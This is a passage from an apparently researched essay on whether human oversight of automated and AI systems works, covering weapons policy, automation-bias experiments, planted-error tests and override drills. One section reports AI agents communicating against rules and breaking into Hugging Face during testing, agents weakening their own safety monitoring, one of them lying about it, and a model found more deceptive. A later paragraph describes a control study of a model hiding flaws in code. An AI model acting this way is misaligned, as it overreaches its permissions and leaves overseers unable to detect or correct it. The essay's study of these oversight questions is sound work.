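The directive devotes much more space to evidence that weapons work than to a person's place in the loop. The armed forces must test these weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat them. They must establish training and doctrine, and retest a weapon if changes to its design or surroundings require it. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask an operator for input. Displays must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to turn its functions off.

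This policy comes closer than the other rules discussed here to requiring proof that intervention works. A realistic test with a trained crew could show how often they stop a wrong engagement. But the policy sets no minimum rate, and a weapon could do well in testing because it rarely made mistakes, leaving the crew few chances to show whether they could stop one.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, must be tested but are exempt from this review. The exemption makes sense if the operator chooses carefully. If the operator accepts whatever target a separate program suggests, the exemption removes a layer of scrutiny because of a human choice that is only nominal, much as Green would predict.

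That separate program may fall outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons. Software like Maven, which American staff expected to flag stale intelligence before the strike in Minab, helps people choose targets but does not fire at them. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain that leads to an attack as a weapon system.

The memorandum was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. Cutting tests would leave commanders with the same formal powers but less evidence about what those powers achieve, though some tests may well be unnecessary.

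### The US–China statement on nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. It is a political statement rather than a treaty, and it requires no inspections or evidence that human control would work.

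The statement still matters because it rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own authority, but it does not limit how much AI may shape the information that reaches the person deciding. A president with a few minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system would be in control of the decision as the statement describes it. NORAD's officers avoided disaster because they could check the original sensors, and neither government promised to preserve that kind of independent check.

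### AI agents that got past their developer's controls

AI developers also rely on human oversight, often of systems that act faster than the officials in Green's survey. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that hundreds had joined the attack.

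OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the break-in. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, writes that the unauthorised communication had been visible inside the company since May, but that its significance became clear only after a security alert in July. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the tests at any point in those two months, but it did not understand what it was seeing, just as Knight Capital's staff did not understand the error emails they received.

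By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports two cases, which OpenAI described later that month, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of those agents falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

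The last two cases involve a problem that older automation rarely posed. An agent with broad access to a company's computers may be able to change the safeguards meant to contain it, even without intending to escape them. If Knight had connected a limit on its faulty program's orders, the program could not have switched it off.

The number of published incidents doesn't show what share of incidents OpenAI catches, because nobody knows how many the company missed. The number is also a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

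### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

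OpenAI gave up a product in a highly competitive market because of a test result, which is good evidence that a developer's power to stop a release can be real. JPMorgan's managers, by contrast, raised their risk limits when the portfolio exceeded them. People at OpenAI had also set a standard beforehand, measured the model against it and had time to act, so the decision did not depend on an overseer reacting in seconds.

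But the company chose both the standard and the tests, and a model could pass the tests and still fail in a way they did not cover. Holding back a release also does not prevent harm during development. The agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, where a developer expects to find dangerous behaviour safely.

### The dispute over giving AI power to decide

In November 2026, AI leaders disagreed publicly about how much authority people should ever give superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than humans. Axios reported that month in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, think humanity will hand over decision-making power and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.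 Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. The views of some employees are not company policy. All three companies compete for customers and influence over regulation, so each has an interest in how the public sees the others.

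Amodei's distinction is sound for a single task but harder to apply when an institution delegates many. A passenger can let software drive and still vote, sue the manufacturer or take the bus, and if the software drives better, insisting on a human driver would lead to more deaths. If a government let AI systems settle most welfare claims, tax audits and bail decisions, each task could be limited, yet officials might no longer have the staff or skills to take the work back. Elected politicians would keep the authority to reverse the policy, but reversing it would become slower and more expensive each year.

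Training a model not to resist oversight would remove one obstacle to human control, but people would still have to notice and understand the model's errors in time. Promises to keep humans in charge do not ensure that they can. Wang, Altman and Amodei could all endorse a rule that a person must be able to overrule the AI and still disagree about which decisions to delegate, who should hold the override, and how often that person would need to catch a serious error before anyone relied on the override.

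## Trials of countermeasures

An institution that overrates its overseers can train them to catch more errors, or it can correct its estimate of how many they catch. In the worked example of the decision to delegate, overseers caught 30 per cent of errors, and they needed to catch 70 per cent for the institution to break even. Training that doubled the catch rate to 60 per cent would have reduced the losses, but the institution would still have lost money by delegating. An accurate estimate would have stopped it from delegating, even if the overseers had not improved. Most trials have nevertheless tested ways to improve overseers, and very few have tested ways to correct delegators' estimates.

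### Practising on the system's failures

People seem to learn much more from seeing a system fail than from hearing that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 23 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check all of this against separate readings, and they all knew the aid might fail. During training, about half also saw it miss two of ten faults.

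In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then stayed silent during the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80 per cent missed that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised. When the aid stayed silent again three faults later, 22 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second missed the fault. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from practice. Practice therefore helps mainly by letting people experience that first failure where it harms nobody. This matters a great deal if the first missed error could be catastrophic, and much less if small errors are common.

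The lesson also did not carry over to wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74 per cent of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested the opposite kind of practice in another experiment with 24 people. Seeing wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, though it did not prevent every error. An exploratory analysis by the same researchers suggested that this practice did not make people watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Overseers may therefore need to practise on each kind of failure they could meet, which is impossible for failures that nobody has imagined.

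Each student in the spacecraft experiment attended two four-hour sessions, but spent most of that time learning the system and taking the test. The training with the aid took only an hour, so an institution that already has a simulator could add failures to its training without much extra time. Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts, because the students took the test on the same day as the training.

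Telling overseers about common mistakes requires even fewer resources. Skitka tried this with 144 students in the simulated cockpit. One group learned that they could check the aid's directives, a second that they must check them, and a third also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of six wrong directives, respectively. The lesson about errors raised the share of wrong directives that students resisted from 36 to 57 per cent. Ordering students to verify directives did not help significantly, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every directive. None of these measures reduced errors of omission.

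In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that, since even the best-trained group followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives. But a partial improvement can still make delegation worthwhile if people were already catching almost enough errors to justify it.

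### Making overseers accountable

Another approach is to make overseers answer for their results. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable.

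Professionals have responded less. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made airline pilots accountable, perhaps because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people to select job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Stressing their responsibility did not make them check the AI's recommendations significantly more, but telling them that the AI could make errors did.

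Accountability is easy to introduce, but it can backfire if overseers have to explain only their overrides. An institution could avoid this by asking them to justify a random sample of their approvals and rejections, though this suggestion is based on reasoning rather than experiments. The experiments with students were also too short to show whether accountability keeps working after months of routine.

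### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that make people think before they accept a recommendation. In an early test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to make it healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion at once with a simple explanation, but they liked their designs less. People who enjoy difficult thinking benefited the most, so the designs may help least with overseers who don't enjoy it, the group that most needs them.

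Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether a defendant was guilty, and those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists and cardiologists made more accurate diagnoses overall when they saw the AI's advice first, although wrong advice also misled them more. Doctors who decided first sometimes stuck with their own mistaken diagnoses.

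*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) shows this tradeoff in more detail. About 400 Americans solved logic problems and estimated quantities, such as the number of chickpeas in a jar. They answered, saw advice from GPT-4o (a language model) and could then change their answer. The researchers made half of the advice good and half bad. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the estimates, any move towards the advice counts as using it.

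| Form of advice | Used good advice (logic) | Resisted bad advice (logic) | Used good advice (estimates) | Resisted bad advice (estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

All participants decided before seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot show how much deciding first helped. Deciding first was not enough, though, because people who saw plain advice on the logic problems still accepted 56 per cent of the bad answers.

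Leaving out the final answer made people resist more bad advice in both tasks, but in the estimates it also clearly reduced their use of good advice. Suppose a person and a system disagree in 100 such cases, and the system is right in 90 of them. Leaving out the answer would make the person resist about three more pieces of bad advice and ignore about 22 more pieces of good advice. This would be worthwhile only if following bad advice did nearly eight times as much harm as ignoring good advice, which may be true of a missile strike but probably not of a forecast of bicycle rentals.

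Only the reminder to verify significantly improved the balance between using good advice and resisting bad advice, and only on the logic problems. Skitka's similar prompt had no effect, and people may stop noticing a reminder that appears every time.

Longer AI output may need different methods. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The group that only identified assumptions accepted faulty work least often. It did significantly better than the group that only considered changes, but not significantly better than the group that did neither.

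In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people, reviews from the assumptions group even appeared less accurate than reviews from people who did neither exercise. The abstract's claim that looking for assumptions was the most effective method therefore needs caution. Participants thought considering changes was more helpful, so an institution should not choose an exercise by asking its overseers which they prefer.

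A simpler measure is to make the system easier to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when this took extra effort. The report treats accurate expectations of a system and measures against mental shortcuts as potential remedies, and notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability. The trials also support caution. Practice on failures has produced large improvements in small experiments, while forcing designs help in some tasks and can make people ignore good advice in others.

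### Teaching delegators to compare

Friedman's two-minute training made officials more cautious, but delegators also need to compare results with and without oversight, because improving overseers does not necessarily make delegators' beliefs more accurate.

Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013) taught adolescents to make this kind of comparison in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*. The lesson explained why an experiment needs a control group and why it matters how often an outcome happens without the supposed cause. Half of the students judged a useless fictional medicine before the lesson and half judged it afterwards, and those who had already had the lesson made more realistic judgments. Martínez and colleagues (2024) provided unusually good evidence that a correction can last when they tested the lesson with 1,668 students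 in 40 Spanish schools and found that it still had an effect six months later.

The same comparison would help the delegator in the worked example. With overseers who catch 30 per cent of errors, 99.3 per cent of decisions turn out well, but 99 per cent would turn out well without any overseers. A board that sees only the 99.3 per cent figure could easily credit the overseers with the system's reliability. Nobody seems to have tested whether the lesson changes how boards or commanders judge oversight, but a short class would be inexpensive to try.

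Letting delegators use the system themselves may raise their confidence even when they miss its omissions. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. In one experiment with 300 participants, they gave some, chosen at random, an AI-written plan with an important step removed. Receiving the plan raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. People who relied on such plans wrote more detailed answers but often failed to check for what was missing. A demonstration for senior managers could have a similar effect if nobody tells them afterwards what they overlooked.

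Feedback on accuracy may be a better correction. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, researchers randomly held some accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts and others for the quality of their reasoning. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts, and their lead grew over time. An institution could ask delegators to write down the catch rate they expect, then measure the real one. Having to explain the gap might improve their next estimate.

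### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Airports already measure how well people spot rare dangers. In a method called threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screening officer reports the threat, the software records a hit and displays a message that the threat was fictional. If the officer lets the bag through, it records a miss and shows what the officer missed. This lets airports estimate detection rates without waiting for an attack, and gives officers practice with immediate feedback.

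A bank could test its fraud analysts in the same way by adding faulty rules to those its AI agent proposes. It would count a faulty rule as caught only if an analyst rejected it before it would have gone live, and it would also have to count the sound rules that analysts rejected.

A trial must not cause the harm that the countermeasure is meant to prevent. A bank that tests its analysts by planting deliberately faulty rules would need software that automatically withdraws any they approve. An army should use a simulator rather than put false targets into a live system. NORAD's false alarm of 1979 began when data from a simulated attack entered the live warning computers.

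Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If overseers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the observed catch rate is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. The last column of the table shows what the interval means in the worked example, where the break-even rate is also 70 per cent.

| Planted errors caught | Observed catch rate | 95% interval | Net result per decision |
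|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% | −$220,000 to +$150,000 |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% | −$30,000 to +$190,000 |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% | +$10,000 to +$170,000 |

A test with 100 planted errors can settle whether this institution should delegate if the true rate is well above 70 per cent, but 20 errors are too few. If the true rate is very close to 70 per cent, no practical test will settle the question, but the institution will gain or lose little on average whichever option it chooses.

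To show with 95 per cent confidence that overseers catch at least 90 per cent of errors, an institution can plant 29 errors and require the overseers to catch every one, because overseers who catch exactly 90 per cent would pass this test only 4.7 per cent of the time. A team that catches 95 per cent of errors would still fail it 77 per cent of the time. The institution could allow one miss if it plants 46 errors, but it must choose the number in advance, because the stated confidence would not hold if it kept testing until the result looked good.

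The test should also report results separately for each type of error. Overseers who catch all 50 planted spelling mistakes but none of the 50 planted wrong targets have an overall detection rate of 50 per cent, which is not their rate for either type. An institution that cares mainly about wrong targets needs to plant enough of them to measure that detection rate separately.

### Why planted errors may be easier than real ones

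People can plant only errors they have thought of, while real errors can be ones that nobody expected. The cases that fool a system also often fool people, as the mammography studies showed. Suppose overseers catch 90 per cent of planted errors, but only 60 per cent of real errors resemble the planted ones. If they catch 30 per cent of the rest, their true catch rate is 66 per cent, which is below break-even in the worked example.

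Planted errors may also look artificial. An analyst might notice that test cases always arrive on Monday or lack the usual attachments. Testers can reduce this problem by reusing the system's real errors, especially ones that overseers missed and a later audit found.

The frequency of planted errors also affects how hard people look. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. If a bank plants an error in every tenth case to get a quick result, it will probably overestimate how well its analysts ordinarily do. If it plants one in every hundred, it will need 10,000 cases to test its analysts on 100 errors.

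The bank could instead keep planting errors permanently. Analysts who expect one every day may stay more alert and catch more real errors, which would make the test a countermeasure as well as a measurement. The measured rate would then apply only while the planting continued.

Overriding a planted error is also easier when doing so has no consequences, as in the military experiments. Testers can hide which cases are fictional until after the decision, but they cannot easily reproduce the pressure of a real operation. Showing a picture of a gun on a screen also tests only one part of an airport checkpoint. In undercover tests of the whole checkpoint, including the searches of passengers, testers got mock weapons or explosives past American airport officers in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported in 2015.

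If AI agents could hide what they do, random mistakes would be a poor substitute in tests for errors designed to escape notice. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) had a language model try to slip hidden flaws into computer code, then measured how often their safeguards let one through. Such a test depends on how well the model attacks, but it resembles the danger more closely than a list of mistakes that people made up.

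Planted errors could also be harder to detect than real ones, if testers enjoy inventing tricky cases. Whenever an institution discovers a real error, it should therefore check whether its tests included anything similar.

### Timed override drills

Someone who can recognise an error on a screen may still take too long to stop it, as Knight Capital's staff did. In a timed drill, testers introduce a fault into a copy of the system without warning and measure how long people take to notice it, decide what to do and shut the system down. The separate times show where the delay is. If staff notice within a minute but then spend 20 minutes looking for someone with the authority to act, better alarms will not help.

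The best evidence comes from flight simulators. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies that they had practised, such as an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well when an emergency came in the familiar way, but much less consistently when it came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues (2018) trained ten pilots with unpredictable and varied problems and ten with predictable ones, and the group with varied training coped better with a surprise. If staff know when a drill will take place, it may therefore overstate how quickly they would react to a real failure.

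Drills also need repeating. Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled studies of how skills fade and found that performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower after more than a year without practice. The rate of decline varied with the task, so an institution would have to measure how quickly its own staff's performance declines.

Similar trials with people who oversee AI seem to be lacking, so the case for drills there rests on these results and on Knight's experience. Drills take staff away from their work, and practising on a live system can interrupt the system. Frequent drills could also make people too quick to press the button. Testers can check for that by including harmless oddities that staff should leave alone.

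### Independent review

The team that proposes a system has a reason to plant errors that are easy to catch and to announce drills in advance. An institution can have outsiders run the tests instead, but they may also want to please whoever pays them.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that changed this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The trial assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under these rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer expect a favourable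 report.

The trial is strong evidence that reviewers become more honest when the organisation under review does not choose or pay them. It is less clear that they would become better at judging human oversight, which is harder to measure than chimney emissions. The trial also changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements mattered most. Green's proposal that agencies prove their oversight works before adopting an algorithm would depend on the same details, because an agency that runs its own tests can choose easy ones.

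Outside reviewers need access to the system and to the people who oversee it, which may be hard to get for a secret weapon or a bank's trading software. A separate team inside the institution could have that access, and it would be somewhat independent if it reported to someone who would not gain from the system's approval.

### Staged and reversible delegation

An institution that is unsure about its overseers can delegate gradually. A bank might first have an AI system make recommendations that nobody sees or acts on, and compare them with its staff's decisions. It could then let the system handle small cases under supervision, and raise the limit only when the whole confidence interval for the catch rate in tests is above break-even. Tomašev and colleagues propose a related approach, in which the amount of oversight varies with the task and the system calls in a person when a situation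 is unclear. They have not tested it, and it would depend on the system recognising such situations.

Delegating in stages limits the cost of a mistake. In the worked example, if the true catch rate is 30 per cent, delegating 100 decisions would lead to an average net loss of $40 million, compared with $4 billion for 10,000. But the institution may not learn anything from the first stage. There is about a 50 per cent chance that no harmful error would get through in those 100 decisions, and the delegator might then expand with more confidence than before. A small first stage therefore needs planted errors to be informative. The institution should also decide beforehand what result would make it stop, since managers who want to expand can otherwise find reasons to ignore a bad one, as JPMorgan's did when they raised their risk limits.

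Results from small cases may not apply to large ones. Fraudsters will try harder to steal $1 million than $100, and analysts may be less willing to delay an important customer, so the bank would need to repeat its tests at each stage.

An institution can test delegation directly when mistakes are common enough to count. Lång and colleagues (2023) ran such a trial with more than 80,000 women in Sweden who came for breast-cancer screening. For a randomly chosen half, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read the X-rays, and also marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.1 without it, and required 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists. The trial compared the results of the whole arrangement with and without AI, so it did not need to estimate a catch rate. An army could not run such a trial on nuclear warnings,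 because it would have to wait for real attacks to count the ones it missed.

Delegation is reversible only if people can still do the work. A bank could check this by running a department without the system for a day every few months and comparing the results with earlier ones. Evidence that skills fade supports the idea, but nobody seems to have tested how often such days are necessary. They would cost money, and customers might wait longer. Even if staff could still do the work, the bank could take back authority only over future decisions. For a decision that nobody can undo, such as a missile launch, testing has to come before the system has any authority.
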